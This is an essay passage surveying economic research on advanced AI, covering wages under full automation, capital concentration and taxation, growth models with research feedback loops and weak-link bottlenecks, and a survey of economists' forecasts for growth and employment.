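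Now suppose that each loaf needs wheat from a patch of land, and that the owners of solar farms and data centers bid up the rent until the land for one loaf costs 50 cents. Her comparative advantage in baking hasn't changed, but a loaf now costs 70 cents and she still earns 20 cents for an hour of baking, so she can afford less than a third of a loaf. She can't go back to self-sufficiency either, unless she owns land.

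Comparative advantage therefore guarantees some wage at which hiring a person makes sense, though she may not be able to live on it. Even that guarantee fails if employing people has extra costs, such as checking their work or waiting for them to finish. If supervising the baker took six minutes of robot time per loaf, this would use up the whole 20 cents. In a 2026 interview with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explored how hard it might be to fit human employees into a machine economy.

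Restrepo concedes that his proof fails when land or other resources are scarce. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, but people who earn wages and pay rent could be worse off even if that total rose.

### Work that people want people to do

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators watch to see them struggle. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are very strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a team of superhuman ones was available at any hour, or deny a sick child a better doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

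Both are probably right about their own examples. Patients see a human doctor in order to get well, while sports fans want to watch a person run and wouldn't accept a faster machine instead. But sport employs few people, and most of the money goes to the best of them. To support wages in general, services provided by humans would need to be more like child care or restaurants, where people may well prefer a human but price also matters a great deal.

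How much a preference for human-made services supports wages depends on the share of income people spend on them. Suppose that wages are $60 of a total income of $100, and that after full automation wages come only from human-made services, on which people spend 10 percent of income. Total wages fall from $60 to $10. They return to $60 once total income reaches $600, which takes 11 years at 18 percent growth and about 60 years at 3 percent. If the 10 percent share holds after that, wages keep growing with the economy and labor's share of income never reaches zero.

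The important assumption is that the share holds. Thompson and colleagues note that it could rise, because richer people spend more of their income on things like health care, entertainment and education. Trammell and Patel point out in a footnote to an essay on inequality that it could also fall, even if machines don't entirely replace human performers. This would happen if people regarded the machine-made version as a fairly good substitute and didn't shift much of their spending to the human one as machine-made goods became plentiful.

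Korinek and Suh call such occupations "nostalgic jobs" and expect some of them to fade. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, for example, it would be hard to justify keeping the humans. A government could also keep jobs human by law. In their 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would keep rising, but output would eventually be almost 100 percent lower than it could have been. A government could pay everyone more than the protected wage with far less than the lost output. So the case for protecting jobs by law would have to rest on what work means to people, or on a fear that the government wouldn't pay.

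### Who owns the machines

If wages become a small part of income, who owns capital matters much more. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revisit economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more capital, each machine became less useful for lack of workers, so returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove that correction because machines would no longer need workers.

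Piketty's mechanism would then operate unchecked. If two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its income, the first will be about 78 times as rich after 50 years. Today the second family's children could catch up by working hard or starting a company, but Trammell and Patel expect neither to be possible once machines do the work and run the companies. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their plentiful labor more productive.

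Income and wealth are also very unequal to begin with. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Many families of modest means own a house, but housing is not capital that can be used to build robots.

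Trammell and Patel say that people may still work under full automation and that their pay could even be very high. They predict extreme inequality rather than low wages, and they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, as essentially the only way to prevent it.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share is very different from one that reaches 100 percent, and calls Trammell and Patel's endpoint a "knife-edge". For capital to accumulate forever, it must always earn enough to cover its depreciation and the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers require for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, an investor would need to earn about 35 percent a year before depreciation,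 forever.

Faster depreciation would slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, raising the depreciation rate from 10 to 30 percent a year would cut growth under full automation from 18 to 8 percent. But "knife-edge" is too strong, since any return above the hurdle is enough and a productive enough machine would easily exceed it. Albrecht is also mistaken in saying that labor becomes worthless if capital is a perfect substitute for it, because a worker who is interchangeable with a machine earns what the machine earns.

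Albrecht has a stronger argument about land, which would stop accumulation and leave labor with a positive share of income, though that share could be minute. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, one unit of land per worker and 10 percent of income going to land, labor's share settles below a thousandth of 1 percent. If land takes 30 percent of income, labor's share is about 3 percent. The difference between 3 percent and zero matters to anyone who lives on wages, but in either case nearly all income goes to the owners of machines and land.

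### What to tax

Albrecht also objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as they are still needed. Investors who don't get their required return build fewer machines, and the remaining workers have less to work with. At F = 0.7 in the earlier table, a tax that reduced capital from 16 units to 4 would cut the wage from 6.2 to 2.0. At full automation, the same tax would leave the wage at 1. A capital tax that makes sense at full automation could therefore do a lot of damage before then.

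Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, focus on timing. Governments now rely mostly on taxing labor, which can raise only a limited amount. If people work half a percent less for each 1 percent cut in take-home pay, and labor's share of income falls below about 29 percent, no wage tax could raise the 25 percent of GDP that the United States now collects in taxes. At that threshold, the tax rate would be nearly 88 percent.

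In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, machines produce most goods but people still consume them, and the main tax should be on consumption. Such a tax reaches wealth as well as wages without penalizing saving. With a 50 percent sales tax, someone with $150 can buy goods worth $100 today. If she invests the money at 10 percent for a year, she has $165 and can buy goods worth $110, so waiting still earns her 10 percent. A 50 percent tax on her investment income would cut that to 5 percent. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise as much as all current US taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary returns on capital only where evasion or other practical limits kept the consumption tax too low. They would also tax rents from assets such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, since a higher tax on land doesn't reduce the supply of it.

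After economists objected to the essay's case for taxing capital, Trammell added a note accepting that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be efficient in a fully automated economy. But the tax would still let ownership concentrate completely, and he and Patel care about who controls the machines as well as who consumes. They also doubt that the tax would be politically secure, because the rich could delay spending until a friendlier government lowered it.

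Capital can also leave the country, and full automation would let it leave faster. If investors put all their new investment in the country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as its rival in around a decade at 5 percent returns, and in less than a year at 100 percent returns. A consumption tax would avoid most of this problem, since people care more about where they live than about where their machines are. But it would not help countries whose residents own few machines.

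In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the possible change in taxation to the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late. Korinek and Lockwood suggest preparing now by strengthening consumption taxes and setting up public funds that own shares in AI companies. These funds would pay out most in the scenarios where wages do worst, and would cost relatively little if AI disappointed.

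In the second stage, AI systems use a growing part of what they produce for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption doesn't reach that part. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to managing a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In the simplest version, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. If that capital would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year, people could take 4 percent of it every year and it would still grow by about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that a human government could still collect the tax from systems that produce nearly everything.

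## Whether growth accelerates without limit or meets bottlenecks

Living standards after full automation would depend largely on how fast the economy grew. Output doubles about every four years at 18 percent annual growth, the rate in Korinek and Suh's example, but takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent. Economists who disagree about which rate is more likely use much the same growth models, and some have written papers together. They differ over a few numbers in those models, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much one scarce task holds back the rest.

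### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek sort the possibilities for growth by what AI automates. If machines can do all the work of making things, including more machines, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, B is what each worker produces, and A is roughly the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If each machine builds enough in a year to replace itself and add 0.3 of another, the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year. If machines also improve, A rises and growth keeps speeding up.

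Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about saving, people would put enough of the extra output into building machines, rather than consuming it, to keep growth accelerating. They also show that full automation could arrive without rapid progress in robotics, as long as robots can do all human work at some price. For example, if a robot costs a constant $200,000 a year and a worker's wage starts at $60,000 and rises by 2 percent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 61 years.

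Scarce land and minerals would slow this down. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today. If their share stayed at 5 percent, output in a fully automated economy would grow 20 times as fast as technology. When capital receives a third of income, roughly its share today, output per worker grows one and a half times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, full automation would therefore raise annual growth from 1.5 to 20 percent.

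The effects of automating research alone are less certain. In the standard equation, technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ, where A now stands for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers. If AI does the research, capital replaces the researchers, and capital rises with output, which rises with technology. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ−β) × L^λ, where L is now the workforce that produces goods.

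Whether growth accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose technology doubles, so the economy can afford twice as many AI researchers. Bloom and his co-authors estimated a ratio λ/β of one third for the whole economy. At that ratio, with λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas become eight times as hard to find, and technology grows only a quarter as fast as before. At a ratio of 5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, ideas become only 15 percent harder to find, and technology grows 74 percent faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

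At Bloom's ratio, automating research would not cause explosive growth. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, technology's long-run growth would rise only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, though there could still be a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of researchers in the world now. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. If AI raised total research effort 64-fold and kept it there, technology would eventually be four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 64 is 4), an advance that takes 70 years at 2 percent growth.

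The ratio could also be higher for AI than for people. The average ability of researchers seems to have fallen as the profession has grown, whereas a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI. Corrected for this decline, the ratio is about three fifths by one estimate. Larger AI systems might also combine more ideas at once than a brain can. But scientists have to run some experiments one after another, so beyond a certain point extra researchers may add nothing. A company that expects a rival to overtake its invention within weeks also has little reason to pay for the research.

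If AI automates both production and research, almost any positive returns to research are enough for explosive growth. Even if natural resources account for 5 percent of income, the returns to research (λ/β) only have to exceed 0.05, far below Bloom's estimate.

| What AI automates | Condition | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology stays the same | Fast but constant |
| Production | Technology improves steadily | Keeps accelerating |
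| Production | As above, but resources earn 5% of income | Constant, at 20 times the growth rate of technology |
| Research | λ/β below 1 | Temporary boom, then slightly faster than before |
| Research | λ/β above 1 | Explosive |
| Research | Extra researchers eventually add nothing | Bounded |
| Both | Resources earn 5% of income, λ/β above 0.05 | Explosive |

"Explosive" here means that growth accelerates toward infinite output at a definite date. A real economy would hit some limit first, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration. This definition differs from the 30 percent threshold that Davidson and others use, since growth can be on an explosive path and stay well below 30 percent for decades.

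### Feedback loops between fields

The ratio varies widely between fields, which a single figure for the whole economy does not show. The efficiency of computer chips has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the workforce improving them has grown a fifth as fast, which implies a ratio of about 5. In AI software, the compute needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers grew slightly more slowly than efficiency did, so Trammell and Korinek infer a ratio above 1.

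Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network of research fields. Advances in one field can speed up research in others, as when better chips let software researchers run more AI, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes in the model if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

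A simplified example with only software and chips shows how the loops add up. Suppose better software and better chips both multiply the number of AI researchers, and AI does all the research in both fields. Growth then accelerates if the two ratios add up to more than 1. With software at 0.7 and chips at 0.4, neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. If AI does only part of a field's research, that field's ratio counts in proportion. With software at 0.8 and AI doing 5 percent of chip research at a ratio of 5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05. (This assumes an elasticity of 1 between AI's research tasks and people's. With a lower elasticity, the human part would hold progress back more.)

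A little automation outside software can therefore matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of other research, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the paper's authors, estimates by judgment how likely three feedback loops are to sustain an acceleration. It gives software about a 50 percent chance of doing so by itself, better chip technology 65 percent, and the production of more chips 80 percent. Chip production is also likely to be the slowest loop, since chip factories take years to build.

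The estimate for software is the least reliable because it assumes that the whole gain in efficiency came from the growing number of researchers, who also had far more compute for their experiments. If that compute grew fourfold a year, as the compute used to train the best models did, then each doubling of efficiency took two doublings of compute, and the ratio with compute as the input is about 0.5. Progress would then slow down at a laboratory that replaced all its researchers with AI but couldn't get more chips.

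### Weak links

A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that the computer's owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to weak links, the essential tasks that are hard to improve. For example, a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it.

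Suppose that tasks taking a share s of all spending become free, and that the workers and machines that used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Take 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If one of them becomes free, s is 5 percent. Spreading its workers over the other 19 tasks raises output by about 5 percent, and no longer being short of the free task adds about 5 percent more, for a total of 11 percent. If tasks taking 90 percent of spending become free, each of these effects is tenfold, and output rises a hundredfold.

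In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) also consider what happens if nobody moves. The exponent is then −σ/(1 − σ), which leaves only the second effect. The table shows output in each case as a multiple of its original level.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
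| 5% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, infinitely fast and at no cost. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. That is a fair estimate of the immediate effect but too low for the long run, because displaced workers would eventually take other jobs. If they all did, output would rise by nearly 80 percent.

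The lower rows of the table are very different, since a hundredfold increase over 17 years would mean growth of about 31 percent a year. Growth can therefore exceed 30 percent even with weak links, but they delay it until machines do most of the work, and they cap output if some tasks always need people. Charles Jones (2026) also says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

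Jones and Tonetti have two main pieces of evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. The first is that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor average 0.3 in one review of many studies and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent papers. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can replace workers with machines within a task as well as shift between tasks. The second is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers became much more plentiful, but their price fell even faster, as one would expect if they could not easily replace other inputs.

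In their model of the future, automation produces ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

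Even the slow scenario is close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in one number, and growth becomes explosive when that number exceeds 1. In the slow scenario it is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year, though the economy approaches this rate very slowly. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent. By their approximation, the number passes 1 if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they estimate the historical rate at 1.7 percent.

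That estimate comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". It was a sensible way to get numbers that nobody had collected, but the results depend heavily on it. In the baseline, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

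The results are also still changing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February conversation with Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In the March version of the paper, holding automation at its 1950 level would have removed 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity since then, though the figure for several industries since 1987 is about half. Either way, the result partly supports the optimists, because if past growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks, a technology that does this much faster should matter a great deal.

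*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives largely to weak links. Some critics accept weak links but dispute the timing. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak in the summer of 2026, reports in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger, who thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, expects at least 30 percent.

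If there are plenty of machines for the automated tasks and workers are free to move, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 12 percent of the remaining human tasks every year at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 17 percent at 0.3. These rates are seven to ten times the historical pace of automation, so the choice between the two elasticities matters less than whether automation can proceed that fast, and for how long.

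### Bottlenecks in research

Research has weak links too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the innovation economist Benjamin Jones names three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back. He calls the extra progress from smarter AI the "marginal returns to intelligence".

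The returns to more capable AI can fall quickly. Suppose AI does a share s of a field's research tasks and is q times as productive as people at them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and researchers don't move to other tasks, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − s) + s/q). If AI does half the tasks ten times as productively, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI a hundred times as productive raises this only to 1.98, and no further gain in its productivity can raise it past 2. If the AI stays ten times as productive but does 90 percent of the tasks, research goes 5.3 times as fast.

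By this reasoning, a field gains more from AI that can do a wider range of its work than from AI that excels at part of it. The outlook also varies between fields. An AI can write, run and debug a program entirely on a computer, but a new cancer drug has to be tested in patients, and measuring five-year survival takes at least five years. The same reasoning explains why faster research adds so little by 2030 in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

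A more capable AI could also make better use of the bottleneck. If one in ten drug candidates passes its trials, an AI that chose candidates well enough for five in ten to pass would produce five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, without shortening any of them. It might also identify experiments that are unnecessary. Benjamin Jones's framework can include this by treating AI as contributing to trials as well as to laboratory work, but then the fixed part of research is smaller than it looks.

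Trammell and Korinek raise a more fundamental problem, which is that much useful knowledge comes from ordinary economic activity, as when a factory discovers which parts break. AI systems learned quickly from the internet because people had already written down so much. If further progress needs new information from economic activity, even millions of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would have to wait for the economy to produce it, and research could speed up only as fast as the economy does.

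### What would tell the two sides apart

National growth statistics will be slow to show whether growth accelerates without limit or meets bottlenecks, so narrower measurements would be more useful. Trammell and Korinek report that Nordhaus's tests, repeated with data up to 2025, still show no approaching singularity. But they add that such data would give little warning of an explosion led by AI research. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy heading for a growth explosion looks the same for about 75 years as one that will stall on the last tasks still done by humans.

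Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates exceed 1. Past estimates may also be too low for the long run. The elasticity between energy and other inputs, for instance, is often well below 1 at first but rises considerably as firms replace equipment and redesign what they make. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people will probably keep doing for decades, but a builder who couldn't find electricians might put up new houses from factory-made sections instead.

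The computer share of income offers a test of Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. If the share keeps falling while compute gets cheaper, that supports a low elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs. If it rises well above its dot-com peak, either compute replaces other inputs more easily than they think or it is taking over new tasks quickly, and either would count against the scenario. A jump during a boom in chip prices would be much weaker evidence.

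The pace of automation is worth measuring directly, with an annual survey that asks firms which tasks people still do. A rate that stayed near 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks per year would favor the slow scenario. Jones and Tonetti put the rate at a little over 4 percent in the computer industry, so a similar rate across the whole economy would favor the fast scenario. The survey should count only tasks that machines have actually taken over.

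The evidence so far on whether physical experiments limit AI-driven progress is mostly about individual successes. Trammell and Korinek cite the AI system that predicted how proteins fold, which earned Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, but a predicted protein structure is only an early step toward a drug. A better measure would be the number of useful treatments that pass trials each year, compared with the number of trials. If AI increased only the number of drug candidates waiting for a trial, the bottlenecks Benjamin Jones describes would still be limiting progress.

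AI research needs compute to run experiments. The cleanest test of whether this limits progress would be for a company to increase its number of AI researchers tenfold while keeping the compute for experiments the same. If software efficiency then improved much faster, and kept doing so as the easy ideas ran out, that would be evidence for the software loop Davidson and colleagues describe. It would be evidence against the loop if the new researchers spent most of their time waiting for compute.

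**Compute and energy.** Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US GDP, so spending on it could rise fivefold and still be under 10 percent. Human energy use is less than 1/5,000 of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface. These limits leave room for a takeoff, but not a long one. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would match that solar energy in about 32 years. At 3 percent a year, it would take nearly three centuries. Efficiency gains would extend both periods.

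Too few power plants or chip factories could still hold back growth long before then. The elasticity for energy is low in the short run, so a shortage lasting a few years could be costly even with abundant sunlight. A steady rise in energy's share of income, despite heavy investment in supply, would suggest that energy had begun to limit growth. That limit would also slow Restrepo's compute-driven economy.

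Everything in the production half of Trammell and Korinek's survey depends on machines that can build and maintain other machines. They describe robotics as progressing more slowly than AI for mental work, and they find little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their scenarios, which is largely why those scenarios stop at 2030.

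The key quantity is A, the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Economists could approximate it by tracking how many hours of human work go into each new robot, including work in mines and at parts suppliers, and how long a robot factory takes to produce the equipment for another one. If the human hours fell toward zero and a factory could equip another in a year or two, research bottlenecks would matter much less, because an economy of self-copying machines can grow very fast without new ideas. If people still had to install, repair and supply the robots, those jobs would be the weak links that limit growth.

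## How much change economists expect, and where they disagree

Few economists have built models of an economy with self-copying machines, so those models are a poor guide to what the profession expects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, people who work on AI, forecasters with a proven record and members of the public. Six months later, Korinek and colleagues published the model behind Anthropic's scenarios, which calculates growth, wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI.

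If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.3 percent a year up to 2030, whereas growth reaches 15 percent in the model's extreme scenario. More than half of that gap arises because the two groups measured different things.

### Three speeds of AI progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 policy researchers), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

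- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances with human assistants, and robotaxis can drive wherever a person can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It can write a prize-winning novel and run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

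AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The descriptions specify what AI can do but not how much firms use it.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. Every group considered it the least likely of the three.

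### Growth close to trend

The median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Most official and private forecasts for the first period are slightly lower, at around 2 percent. The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

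| Group | Growth 2025–29 | Same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | Same, if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists expect AI to improve a lot and growth to change little, and these forecasts are consistent with each other. They expect growth of 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, the average is 2.5 percent. They still expect more from AI than Acemoglu does. In their forecasts, moving from slow to moderate progress adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, while he expects all of AI to add about 0.1.

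Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median AI expert expects growth of only 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

Economists expect larger changes in work and wealth. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. They also expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs, but the figure would also include people who retired early because AI had made them richer. AI may not make many people much richer, though. The economists forecast that rapid progress would make GDP in 2050 about 25 percent larger than they otherwise expect, but median household income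 only about 7 percent higher.

When economists explained their growth forecasts in writing, they most often said that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. Others cited trade wars, an aging population, or the energy and chip bottlenecks that also appear in growth models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is a weak argument about the rapid scenario, because no economy has had the kind of AI that scenario describes. The fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth mostly based their forecasts on AI producing major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

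Economists and the public differ far more about policy than about growth. Among economists, 72 percent support retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 percent support a guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more, compared with 57 percent of the public. A basic income of $1,000 a month is supported by 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public. Karger and colleagues didn't specify a pace of AI progress when they asked about these policies, so the answers don't show what economists would support if progress were rapid.

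### Disagreement about effects and about arrival

Cunningham had argued in October 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, economists who expected the same AI would forecast roughly the same growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining all the economists' forecasts into one distribution of possible outcomes. To find where the spread came from, they divided the distribution's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

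| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI's effects and everything else | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
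| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about outcomes accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in growth forecasts up to 2030 as their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Both are small compared with the uncertainty that individual economists expressed. Economists disagree most about whether people will still work in 2050. AI experts also disagree most about this, and disagreement about outcomes makes up 62 percent of the spread in their forecasts of labor force participation.

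The Marginal Revolution post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* called the study the best set of estimates available. It quoted a statement that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for 5.2 percent of the variance. The paper's figure is 5.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Disagreement between economists accounts for the 0.3 percent in the last row.

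The method doesn't guarantee this result. Karger and colleagues give a made-up example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6 to 8 percent with rapid progress and about 2 percent without it. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Disagreement about the pace then matters more than three times as much as disagreement about outcomes.

The economists' actual answers look different because they think the pace of AI progress has little effect on growth. The published figures imply that they expect average growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Because that gap is so small, disagreement about the pace would explain less of the spread in their forecasts than disagreement about outcomes does now, even if half of them were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't come.

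So Cunningham was wrong about these economists, who would forecast very different growth even if they agreed about AI. But the result doesn't establish why they disagree with people who expect advanced AI to bring growth of 20 or 30 percent. The growth forecasts of people with that belief would depend mainly on when advanced AI arrives, and hardly anyone in the sample seems to share it.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different technologies under the same label. One economist might imagine "rapid progress" as barely beyond moderate, and another as close to full automation. The calculation would then attribute the difference in their growth forecasts to disagreement about economics, even though they actually disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because most of the written explanations that departed from the descriptions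 did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

They also had to merge slow and moderate progress into one category, because they had asked for a full range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for the overall forecast. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore also counts as disagreement about outcomes. This can explain only a small part of the result, because economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart.

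### Who answered, and what they saw

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take their survey, and about 3 percent completed it. They had a category for well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two people in the final sample belonged to it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and 63 percent had never published in a top-five economics journal.

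To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. They say this had minimal effects, which is true of the overall growth forecasts but not of all the others. With rapid progress, the adjustment lowers forecast growth in the late 2040s from 4.0 to 3.5 percent and participation in 2050 from 58 to 55 percent. One respondent accounts for 6 percent of the economists' total weight. The figure of 10 million jobs therefore depends noticeably on a few people's answers.

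The survey's design may also have influenced the answers. Respondents saw a graph of past growth next to the question about future growth, and Karger and colleagues say this may have tied forecasts too closely to history. Before giving probabilities for the three scenarios, respondents read the average answers of an earlier expert panel, which were 30 percent for slow progress, 48 percent for moderate and 22 percent for rapid. The economists' own average for moderate progress was 47 percent.

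The 14 percent for rapid progress is the probability respondents gave that an expert panel would choose that description as the best overall match for 2030. It is not the chance that AI will surpass people at desk work by then, because the rapid description also calls for excellent robots. A world with brilliant software and clumsy robots might count as moderate progress.

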